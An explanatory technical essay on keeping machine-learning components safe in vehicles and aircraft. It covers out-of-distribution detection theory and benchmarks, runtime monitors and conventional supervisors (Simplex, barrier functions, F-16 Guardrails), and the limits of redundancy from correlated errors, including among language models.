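Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable in every situation under consideration. If a share $\alpha$ of future inputs is unfamiliar, the error of a detector $h$ is

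$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its error on familiar inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ its error on unfamiliar ones. Nobody knows $\alpha$ in advance. Fang and colleagues prove that, for the task to be learnable, the lowest achievable errors must combine in the same way:

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

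This can fail if, for example, a camera in thick fog shows both people and a new type of bollard as identical grey shapes. A detector that accepts every shape makes no errors on people, and one that rejects every shape makes no errors on bollards, so the right-hand side is 0. But no single detector can avoid both kinds of error. If 30% of the shapes are bollards, the best choice is to accept every shape and be wrong 30% of the time. If 70% are bollards, the best choice is to reject every shape. The training images show only people in either case, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing.

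Because of such overlaps, no algorithm can learn the task in every possible situation. Fang and colleagues prove that it can be unlearnable even without overlap, for example if the family of functions has limited complexity, can reject any given input and includes a function that accepts infinitely many inputs. For fully connected neural networks without overlap, the task is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that is of little help to an engineer because the number of possible images is enormous and learnability in this sense doesn't establish how many examples are enough. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades of grey has $256^{10{,}000}$ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

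Detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should design different algorithms for different situations and not expect a universal one. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to a measure of how well a detector ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, and again found that learning is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

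*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes the earlier theory as highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. It shows that several negative results become positive under "non-uniform" learnability, which lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. This is a weaker guarantee for a safety engineer, who may not know which case applies.

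### Recent benchmark results

In the usual test, researchers set the threshold so that a detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. Detectors do well when the two kinds of image differ clearly. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) presents a method based on a multimodal language model, which can interpret both pictures and text. In such cases, the method accepted an average of 4.33% of the unfamiliar images.

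Unfamiliar images are harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones. *Catalyst* (2026) introduces a detector that, combined with an earlier method, reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar by 28% on one network and 19% on another, both trained on small photos of 100 kinds of object. But when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones, it was only marginally better than an existing detector.

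In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes. For example, somebody had labelled a photo of a Denison barb, a small fish, as an electric ray. Annotators in another project had rechecked the 50,000 validation photos and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had people re-examine these and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. They tried 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers. The table gives some results for the most accurate classifier, using the best detector for each set.

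| Set of unfamiliar images | Share wrongly accepted as familiar |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| IN1k-OOD, the hardest earlier set | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Even these figures somewhat overstate how well a detector would perform in use, because an engineer has to choose one before knowing what inputs it will receive. But the 655 photos had already misled human labellers, so they are probably harder than most images a camera captures.

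Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight models that match images with written descriptions. The best of these, using a list of extra object names partly written by a language model, still accepted 51% of the unfamiliar photos. This fell to 6% when they gave it the correct names of the objects in the 655 photos. The model could tell the objects apart with the right list, but drawing up that list in advance is the same problem engineers face in specifying everything that may appear on a road.

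Li and colleagues doubt that better scoring methods can enable classifiers trained only on familiar classes to reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. These methods measure whether an input has unusual features or an uncertain label, which is not the same as whether it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell familiar from unfamiliar images using features of both, an advantage that no real monitor has. Even when the features came from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier scored more than 5 percentage points below perfect.

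Adding an "anything else" class helps only if its examples resemble what the system later meets. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in that class but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

### A monitor based on a written rule

Engineers can specify how the outputs should behave over time instead of checking whether an input is familiar. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a system called FAME that takes this approach. Engineers write a safety requirement in signal temporal logic, a mathematical language for rules about quantities that change, and software turns the rule into a monitor. If the outputs break the rule, the monitor can trigger a stop, a switch to a simpler controller or a reduction in speed.

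One study tested a monitor for YOLOv4, a widely used object detector, in a driving simulator. The requirement was that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the requirement 31 times without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor needed less than 0.1% of the detector's processing time.

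In one failure the monitor caught, glare blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector missed a pedestrian in 12 consecutive frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking at close range had vanished. In the two failures it missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the monitor's rule didn't cover mislabelling.

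Yang and Wang propose a new rule that an actual pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". This works in a simulator, where every object's identity is already recorded, but on a road the monitor would need another way to identify each object. The same limitation applies when the detector never classifies a wheelchair user as a pedestrian.

With 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. This rate covers only violations of one chosen requirement, not every dangerous error. Yang and Wang calculate that false alarms could occur in as many as 3.6% of ordinary scenarios. They acknowledge that they tested only one type of rule and one detector, in simulation, and that FAME can't protect against events that no rule covers.

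### Rare errors and false alarms

Even a monitor with good test results can raise mostly false alarms, because dangerous errors are rare. Suppose 1 decision in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, and a monitor catches 95% of these errors but also raises an alarm for 5% of the other decisions. In a million decisions:

- 100 are dangerously wrong, of which the monitor catches 95 and misses 5.
- 999,900 are not, but the monitor raises an alarm for 49,995 of them.

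Of the 50,090 alarms, only 95 are real, or about 1 in 527. If the system makes ten decisions a second, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. A car that stopped for each one could barely move, and the stops would themselves be dangerous in traffic.

Engineers can change the threshold, but a threshold that catches more dangerous decisions also flags more safe ones. Suppose the monitor gives each decision a suspicion score, and the scores of safe and dangerous decisions follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the 95% and 5% above. Other thresholds give the following results per million decisions.

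| Dangerous errors caught | Dangerous errors missed | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 42 | 1,000 | 1 in 18 |
| 95% | 5 | 49,995 | 1 in 527 |
| 99% | 1 | about 168,000 | 1 in about 1,700 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | about 421,000 | 1 in about 4,200 |

Lowering the alarm threshold to catch four more of the 100 dangerous errors adds about 118,000 false alarms. Raising it to eliminate 98% of the false alarms lets 42 dangerous errors through.

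### Errors that matter and repeated evidence

A monitor can raise fewer false alarms by checking only the decisions that affect safety. Mistaking a postbox for a dustbin on the far pavement doesn't make a car less safe. Yang and Wang's rule covers only pedestrians within 30 metres. Suppose 1 decision in 100 concerns an object in the car's path, and all the dangerous errors are among these. A monitor that checks only these decisions checks 10,000 per million and raises 495 false alarms instead of 49,995. About 1 alarm in 6 is then real. The monitor still misses five dangerous errors, and it now has to identify which objects are in the car's path. It may rely on the main network for this, and the network could have got it wrong.

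A camera records the same object in many frames, so a monitor can also check several frames before it triggers a stop. Suppose it requires an alarm in at least three of five successive frames. If the frames are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.12%, and the share of dangerous errors caught rises from 95% to 99.9%. At ten frames a second, five frames take half a second, in which a car doing 120 km/h travels 17 metres. For a threat that develops slowly enough, the large gain in accuracy outweighs this short delay.

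Errors in successive frames are independent only if their cause changes from one frame to the next. Random sensor noise changes, and the view of an object may change as the car approaches it. Low sun, dirt on the lens and a gap in the training data can affect every frame in the same way. If a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate because it raises an alarm on every frame of one scene in twenty, requiring alarms in three frames out of five leaves the rate at 5%.

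A monitor that compares frames can also miss errors that persist from one frame to the next. In the glare scenario, 12 frames failed together, and the monitor caught the failure only because the detector had found the pedestrian earlier. If the detector labels a pedestrian as a statue from the start and the label doesn't change, a hundred more frames add no evidence of the error.

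## Whether a conventional supervisor can contain a learned component

A monitor for silent failures has to determine whether a learned component's output is wrong. Engineers can often avoid this problem by treating the learned component as untrusted and putting a simple conventional part between it and the machine. The conventional part blocks any command that would put the machine in a state from which it could no longer stay safe, so the learned component can be wrong without hurting anyone.

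Using a conventional supervisor to contain a learned component is the strongest case for classical design, and functional safety standards already provide for it. Morikawa and Matsubara explain that if the safety mechanism is sufficiently independent of the learned component, developers can treat the component as not safety-related. The mechanism then has to meet the safety integrity level that the component would otherwise have needed.

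### Simplex

The computer scientist Lui Sha devised the Simplex architecture for control software that is too complex to verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting task. Programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, but they can't prove that a fast one is. They can still use the fast one if a small verified program lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The verified program then checks the order of the result. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while the slow program may need 499,500.

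A steering command is harder to check, because often nobody can say whether it is correct. Sha's solution is to check where the command would lead. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, a 2025 paper on deep learning, lists three parts: a high-performance controller without any guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. They work as follows:

1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
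2. The monitor calculates what state the machine would be in after carrying it out.
3. If the safe controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the command goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over.

Sha gives the real example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller based on Boeing 747 control laws that had been in use for over 25 years. The aircraft should always fly within the limits that the secondary controller can handle. Neither controller is learned, but the same argument applies to one that is. Engineers have to prove that the complex software can't corrupt the secondary controller, that the secondary controller always runs in time, and that it works despite the faults they have assumed. They don't have to prove anything about how the complex controller works internally.

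Safety engineers, including Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, call a similar pairing "doer/checker". The doer does the work and doesn't have to be trusted. The checker, which engineers develop to a high integrity level, tests each output and blocks the unsafe ones. A car on a motorway still needs commands when an output is blocked, so it also needs a fallback. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) discuss this three-part version in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*.

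### A braking rule

A car's supervisor can be a single line of arithmetic. The car drives at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$. The brakes take a time $t$ to respond, during which the car covers $vt$. It then slows at a constant rate $b$, which takes $v/b$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so it covers another $v^2/(2b)$. It stops short of the obstacle if

$$h = d - vt - \frac{v^2}{2b} \ge 0.$$

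The combinations of distance and speed that meet this condition are the safe set. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop.

A supervisor that waits until the gap is below 50 metres acts too late. If it checks ten times a second, the gap may be 51 metres at one check and 49 at the next, and the car then hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. The supervisor must therefore allow a command only if the car will still be in the safe set at the next check. If the learned controller commands a constant speed, the car will be 2 metres closer by then, so the supervisor must reject the command at any gap below 52 metres. If the controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², the limit is about 53.5 metres, because the car will also be going faster.

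Capping the controller's output would not be enough, because at 40 metres even zero acceleration leads to a crash. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 states that limits based only on the current input don't usually suit machines with dynamics, since their state doesn't respond instantly to a command.

The rule also depends on $b$. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s², it needs about 77 metres to stop. If the supervisor still uses 5 m/s² and brakes at 50 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 45 km/h. The supervisor's designers have to assume the worst surface the car will meet or find a reliable way to measure grip.

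### Shields and barrier functions

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so it needs limits during training too. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) notes that rewards alone often don't prevent unsafe behaviour during learning, and that one bad experiment can leave a vehicle unable to recover. A shield removes the unsafe actions before the learner can try them.

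For example, at each step a cart on a track can speed up by one square per step, slow down by one, or keep its speed, and it then moves at the new speed. It is moving at 3 squares per step, with 7 squares left before the edge. If it speeds up to 4, it will have 3 squares left but need 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 to stop, so the shield blocks this. If it stays at 3, it will have 4 left and need 2 + 1 = 3, so the shield allows it. Slowing down is also safe. The learner can try both permitted actions and find out which earns more, without going over the edge. However, it may never learn to avoid the edge by itself, so removing the shield after training could be dangerous.

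A shield may step in abruptly. Control barrier functions can make the intervention gradual by limiting how fast the safety margin $h$ shrinks:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. A large margin may shrink quickly and a small one only slowly. At zero it may not shrink at all, so it never becomes negative. If the car's acceleration is $a$, differentiating the braking rule gives $dh/dt = -v - a(t + v/b)$, and the condition becomes

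$$a \le \frac{\alpha h - v}{t + v/b}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second and the car at 20 m/s, the limits are as follows.

| Gap (metres) | Margin $h$ (metres) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1.1 |
| 90 | 40 | 0 |
| 70 | 20 | −2.2 |
| 50 | 0 | −4.4 |

If the learned controller's command is within the limit, the supervisor passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest command within the limit. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses an aircraft with such a filter around a neural-network autopilot and a human safety pilot as a further layer. To give a smoother ride, the supervisor has to intervene earlier. In the car example, the car has to start slowing at 90 metres instead of 52.

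### Runtime assurance in flight

Aviation engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, applies it to unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions". Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) treats a learned component as one of these functions. Monitors check for unsafe or unexpected behaviour and switch to a safe alternative, and engineers ideally prove that the architecture is correct. The learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but this shouldn't affect safety. Collins used the standard in a demonstration where a neural network taxis an aircraft. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* reports that the system stayed safe when the network had defects.

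The idea of a conventional supervisor is older than its use with neural networks. Flying into the ground has been the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, partly because hard manoeuvres can make pilots disoriented or unconscious. Skoog's NASA presentation, *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, lists the steps of automatic ground collision avoidance: predict the possible escape paths, predict the threat, decide whether evasion is necessary, and evade. To evade, the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up. The system needs data on the terrain and the aircraft's motion, but not on why the pilot isn't pulling up.

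Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a demonstration with a learned component on a Boeing test aircraft. A neural network planned how to avoid another aircraft, and a separate planner prepared a backup. The runtime assurance system predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed the two plans and selected one. The test cases included a deliberately defective network. The slides give no success rates, but they show why such a system might be useful. In a formal analysis, the Boeing network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

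Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report more detailed results from a modified F-16. Their supervisor, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. It takes the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, and also checks that the manoeuvre ends in a safe condition. The result is a number $h$ that is at least zero as long as the backup still works. Guardrails then blends the pilot's command $u_p$ with the backup command $u_b$:

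$$u = (1-\lambda)u_p + \lambda u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,h)}.$$

Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the pilot has control. At the limit, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup has control. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply control passes from one to the other.

The backup was a level 180-degree turn. The radius of such a turn is $V^2/(g\tan\phi)$ at speed $V$ and bank angle $\phi$, or about 2.4 km at 200 m/s and 60 degrees. An aircraft heading straight for the edge of its permitted area must therefore start turning more than 2.4 km away.

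In September 2024, a pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights, trying to break the limits. Guardrails passed all 14. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between those altitudes.

In another test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick against a limit of 4 g, and the aircraft exceeded it by a fraction of a g. The proof behind Guardrails rules out any overshoot, but it relies on simplified equations of motion, and the real aircraft responded with a delay. Designers can set the limit somewhat lower where the aircraft must never exceed 4 g. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 workshop report, describes a similar problem with a robot for removing space debris. The robot's monitors detected deliberately injected faults, but hardware tests exposed gaps in requirements that had looked satisfactory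 in simulation.

These flights don't directly test Guardrails with a learned controller, because it was supervising a human pilot. But its guarantee doesn't depend on who or what gives the commands, and a pilot who tries to exceed the limits is a demanding test. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a supervisor to constrain a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in a detailed simulation of the same aircraft.

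### When a learned detector supplies the distance

An aircraft can measure its own altitude and acceleration with conventional instruments. In the Boeing demonstration, the other aircraft's position came from its radio broadcasts. An automated car usually needs a learned component to detect what is ahead.

If a person is 30 metres ahead of the car in the braking example, the margin is 30 − 50 = −20 metres, and the supervisor should already be braking. But if the detector misses the person and reports that the nearest obstacle is a lorry 200 metres away, the supervisor calculates a margin of 150 metres and lets the car continue, and the car hits the person at 20 m/s. This happens even though the supervisor's arithmetic is right, its software has no fault, and the proof of its braking rule is valid.

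Keeping machine learning out of the supervisor isn't enough if machine learning still supplies its inputs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives good reasons to build supervisors conventionally: they need more assurance than a learned sensor does, and learned parts might make them unverifiable. But in its worked example, the supervisor still gets data from a learned sensor, so any assurance of the whole system has to include that sensor.

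Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that any system that acts in the world needs a model of it, such as a map of nearby road users and where they are heading. In a self-driving car, learned perception builds much of that model. Engineers can give strong assurance for a guard that checks planned actions against the model, but not for the model itself, because they can't analyse or fully test the network that builds it. In their view, engineers must either find a way to assure the model or give the guard a different one that they can assure.

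For the second option, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest something like automatic emergency braking, with a simple sensor such as radar and a rule based on the car's dynamics. They consider strong assurance feasible within a narrow domain, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". They also note that the system may brake unnecessarily or too hard, which could cause a rear-end collision, and that it does nothing about hazards outside its domain.

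One proposal is to add a learned safety system between the main system and the emergency brake. Suppose the main system sees an object, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an obstruction at close range and stop the car abruptly. The intermediate system could notice the unidentified object earlier and have the car change lanes. Engineers can't strongly assure this intermediate system, but it only has to reduce how often the emergency brake is needed.

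A car could also have several emergency systems for different domains, such as motorways and city streets, with a selector to switch between them. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the selector to need machine learning too, though for a simpler task. But if the selector mistook a city street for a motorway, it could switch off the system the car needed.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, criticize the shift in attention from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and argue that safe use should come first. They think conventional guards can support strong assurance, but only for the hazards that a simple model covers. For the other hazards, they want research into perception systems that engineers can assure.

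### Measuring the distance without learning

One could argue that conventional guards can do more, since radar and lidar measure distance directly and a fence needs no measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby's longer report also mentions geofences and isolated tracks as guards that don't need learning.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, show how far this can go on a road. Sha is one of the authors. They build on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional program groups lidar measurements into objects. Its developers derived a condition under which it is certain to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$:

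$$y \ge kx + c,$$

where $k$ and $c$ depend on the sensor and the program. If it detects a critical obstacle that the learned detector missed, it stops the car.

The designers have to decide the smallest obstacle that they promise to detect, and the condition then determines how fast the car can safely go. With illustrative values of 0.01 for $k$ and 0.2 metres for $c$, the program is certain to detect an obstacle 0.7 metres tall from 50 metres away, just far enough for the car in the braking example to stop from 20 m/s. But it is certain to detect a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, from only 10 metres away. To stop within that distance, the car can go no faster than 7.8 m/s, or 28 km/h.

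Perception Simplex only has to establish that an obstacle exists, so a wheelchair user who is tall enough is no harder to detect than anyone else. But its guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car. This makes it useful on motorways with separate carriageways, but it doesn't cover a person crossing the road, as in the Tempe crash.

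The design can also brake when it doesn't need to, because it treats everything in view as if it were in the car's lane. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the conventional layer use lane markings found by the learned system. The conventional layer then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. In their simulated tests with parked obstacles that the learned detector missed, this change reduced unnecessary caution.

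Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if lane detection works and doesn't depend on obstacle detection. If both fail, the new design is riskier than the old one. For example, if the learned system misses a stopped car and also places its own car's lane one lane too far left, the conventional layer may only release the accelerator when it should brake. They reply that a car that can't find its lane is unsafe anyway, which is true, but the older design would have braked in this case. Both outputs came from the same network in their tests, so low sun might make both wrong at once.

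### Limits that leave little room

TR 5469 warns that a learned component may end up merely imitating its limiter. This is easiest to see with pedestrians. A supervisor can measure how far a person is from the lane but cannot determine whether they are about to step into it, so to be certain of avoiding them, it has to assume that they might.

Suppose a person stands 2 metres from the lane and can walk at 1.5 m/s, so they could reach it in 1.33 seconds. Whenever they start walking, the front of the car must either have passed them by then or be able to stop before it reaches them. This is possible only if the stopping distance is no longer than the distance the car covers in 1.33 seconds:

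$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le 1.33v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \le 2b(1.33 - t).$$

With the earlier values for the brakes, the limit is 8.3 m/s, or 30 km/h. At 20 m/s, the car would have to slow down for anyone within 3.75 metres of its lane. On a busy street, this rule would almost always determine the car's speed. A learned planner that could distinguish people waiting for a bus from people about to cross would make little difference, because the supervisor couldn't rely on it.

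On an empty motorway, the same rule would hardly ever apply, and the planner could choose the speed. In the F-16, the pilot had normal control except near a limit. The value of the learned component depends on how much the supervisor restricts it in ordinary use. Designers can estimate this by recording how often the supervisor would intervene on typical trips.

A supervisor can also give the planner more freedom by letting it replace an unsafe action. In another part of their design, Bansal and colleagues have the conventional layer send the planner the limit it broke. The planner then proposes a new action, and the conventional layer overrides it only if that action is unsafe too. The car might then steer around an obstacle it would otherwise have stopped for. The learned driving model in their main tests couldn't accept such limits, so they tested this part separately with a different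 planner.

### A test for a given hazard

Whether a conventional supervisor could contain a learned component depends on whether the hazard can be stated in quantities measured without that component. The table applies this test to some of the examples so far.

| Hazard | What the supervisor needs to know | Can it measure this without learning? |
|---|---|---|
| A robot arm hits someone who reaches into its cell | Whether anything has crossed the boundary | Yes, with a light curtain |
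| An aircraft leaves its permitted area | Position, speed and heading | Yes, with navigation instruments |
| A car hits a stationary obstacle on a motorway | Distance, speed and grip | Mostly, with radar or lidar, for obstacles above a certain size |
| A car hits someone who steps off the pavement | What the person is about to do | No, so the car must assume the worst and drive slowly |
| A hospital monitor misses that a patient is getting worse | The patient's condition | Only partly, for example through fixed limits on heart rate |

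Even if a supervisor can detect a hazard without learning, it also needs time to act and a safe state to put the machine in. Designers have to consider this for every hazard. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing filters mainly check for problems such as collisions and leaving the drivable area, not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. A delivery drone might safely avoid every obstacle but use so much charge that it can no longer reach a landing site. Battery charge is easy to measure without learning, but the supervisor would check it only if the designers had included that check.

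When a conventional supervisor cannot contain a learned component, designers can sometimes change the surroundings so that it can. No instrument can measure whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road, but a supervisor can work without that measurement if the vehicle runs on a fenced track.

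## Whether redundancy and safety margins carry over

If a car's supervisor relies on a learned detector to identify what is ahead, designers can add a second detector and have the car brake when either one detects a person. They can also leave extra distance in case an estimate is wrong. Engineers have long used such redundancy and safety margins to cope with imperfect parts. Redundancy depends on the safeguard not failing together with the thing it guards, which is also a condition of fail-safe design.

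### Copies of a part and copies of a design

Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, each out of order for one hour in every 1,000. If they wear out independently, both are out of order at once for only one hour in a million. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* attributes the large gains from redundant hardware to this independence of physical wear, and warns that redundant software doesn't automatically bring the same gains.

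Shared conditions can make hardware failures less independent too. Two pumps in the same hot room are both more likely to fail in a heatwave. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* explains common-cause failures by failure probabilities that vary with the operating environment.

Copying a part also copies any design fault in it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that identical programs fail together when they receive an input that triggers the fault. Copies can still help if their inputs or internal states differ slightly. In one set of records, pairs of Tandem computers running the same software in loose synchrony survived 82% of software failures, because many of these failures required an internal state that only one machine was in. Two copies of a pedestrian detector with cameras a metre apart might similarly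 disagree about a half-hidden person. But if the network never learned to recognise wheelchair users, both copies will probably miss them.

Protecting against design faults therefore requires different designs. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the answer that a majority of the programs give.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

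In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

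Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong result when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, not to the specification. Having the programmers work separately couldn't prevent a mistake that several of them were likely to make.

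Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded that the result might not extend to other programs, and that the method could still be useful but might be less reliable than calculations that assume independence predict.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 69 programs written in three programming languages by AI models from several companies. Of these, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with the 115 inputs expected if the programs had failed independently. The main shared mistake, which many programs made, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains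 them.

Redundancy still helped. Single programs failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, and groups of three with a majority vote failed on 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, since the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures. Over two thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none on more than 419, which suggests that voting removed the individual mistakes but left the same shared one in nearly all of these groups.

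### How shared difficulty causes joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate programs might fail together. They imagine all the programs that independent teams might write for a task, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share that fails on input $x$. If we pick two of these programs at random, the chance that both fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

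$$P(\text{both fail}) = \text{average of } \theta^2 = (\text{average of } \theta)^2 + \text{variance of } \theta.$$

The first term is the result for independent failures. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicated.

Suppose two pedestrian detectors each fail on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 input in a million. But suppose all the failures occur on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each detector independently fails 10% of the time. Each detector still fails on 1 input in 1,000 overall, but both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often than if all their failures were independent. The second detector is still worth having, because it makes failures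 ten times rarer, but a designer who assumed independence would expect a thousand times rarer.

The correlation between the two detectors' failures is only about 0.1 in this example. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the joint failure rate of two models in terms of their error rates and the correlation $\rho$ between their errors. If both have the same error rate $p$, it is

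$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p$ at 1 in 1,000, even a small correlation dominates the result.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Both detectors fail on about |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 input in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |

Adding more versions can partly compensate. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a system needs 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion, whereas a calculation that assumes independent failures gives five. But on inputs where most versions fail, a majority vote fails more often than a single version. If 60% of possible detectors miss wheelchair users, a majority vote of three detectors misses them 65% of the time, and a vote of five misses them 68% of the time.

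A car could instead brake whenever any of the three detectors reports a person. It would then miss a wheelchair user only when all three detectors did, which is 22% of the time, but it would also brake for every detector's false alarms. How much harm those false alarms do depends on whether stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. That rule is sensible for trains, but a car on a motorway can't brake hard at every disagreement.

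### Shared errors in learned models

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 describes a form of N-version programming in which developers train several neural networks independently. Whether this works depends on what the networks still share, such as training data. Researchers have recently measured shared errors in language models, which are easy to compare because many of them can answer the same exam questions.

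Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. These percentages don't measure how often two models are wrong on the same question.

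Later studies looked at groups of models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models acted as judges on a set of test items, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of them. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the number of independent judges that the panel was worth is

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2.$$

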